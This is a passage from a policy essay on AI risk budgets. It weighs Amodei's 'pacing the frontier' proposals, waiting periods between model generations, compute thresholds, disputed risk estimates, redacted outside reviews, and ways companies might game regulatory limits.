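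Other industries use a safety case for that purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To judge whether a system is acceptably safe, the reviewer still needs the missing number for how much risk is acceptable.

### Speed limits

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on safety could keep up. His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He rejects the view of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how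 people build AI.

Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, and this is a reason to have a limit. A limit on the risk of Russian roulette with a fair revolver would be pointless, since players could meet it only by not playing. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risk "very small," and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He does not say how small, or what evidence would change his mind.

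According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei does give numbers for one of his proposals, a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

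A waiting period crudely limits the number of exposures. If every generation of models helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. With a risk budget of 1 in 10,000 a year, each generation could then carry a risk of 1 in 260,000 under the 14-day wait and 1 in 40,000 under the 90-day wait. The wait does not by itself make any generation safer, so its value depends on what people learn in the meantime.

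In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström says he thinks Anthropic's offer to slow down is hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's plan to slowing down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If self-improving AI would reach a dangerous level after six more generations, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each generation would add twelve weeks in total, and a 90-day wait about a year and a half.

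The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only the company knew the original date, and the prospectus for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The 14-day rule also exempts research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes that developers show their safeguards are adequate before crossing each capability threshold, but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI had already asked for mandatory national rules in September, and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) says these rules should be based on capabilities.

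Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies, rather than companies, sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Because every developer would face the same thresholds, this plan is the closest of these to a shared risk budget, though the hazard levels would still need to be based on a tolerated amount of risk.

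### A number or a refusal

People who would refuse any option that includes ruin do not need a risk budget, but they still need evidence to decide which systems could cause ruin. A rule that covered every computer program would be useless, and one that required proof of danger would come too late. In practice they would need a proxy for danger, such as the amount of computing used in training. The European Union already applies stricter duties to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues call computing a very imperfect guide to risk, but inspectors can measure it before a model exists, without anyone having to agree on a probability.

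A numerical limit requires much more. By the rule of three, developers would need 600,000 launches without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years at 20 launches a year, to show from experience alone that the risk per launch is below 1 in 200,000. They would have to rely on theory and expert judgment instead, and the chance of a mistake in their argument would probably be larger than the limit.

Suppose three assessors put the risk of a launch at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50. Their average is about 0.7 percent, over a thousand times the allowance, and nearly all of it comes from the third assessor. To meet the allowance, the developer would have to persuade that assessor to lower the estimate or show that it deserves almost no weight. Hiring a different assessor would be easier, so the choice of assessor matters as much as the size of the allowance.

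Outside reviews also depend on what the developer lets reviewers see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it removed nothing. It gave METR much more information for a later study but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusion. A government examiner with a duty of secrecy could see the evidence without publishing it.

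In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that a determined company could probably game any required risk report, and might write one version for the law and another for its own use. Refusal is harder to game in this way, but a company could still describe each new system as a small step from one that regulators had already allowed, or use more efficient training methods to stay just below the computing limit. It could also argue that refusing brings its own risk of ruin because a rival would build the system instead. Amodei uses a version of this argument when he calls a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

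Refusing permission whatever the size of the risk also gives developers no reason to reduce it from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. A numerical limit gives them a reason, but only if regulators refuse whenever the estimate is missing or they can't check it. Otherwise a developer does better by not estimating the risk.
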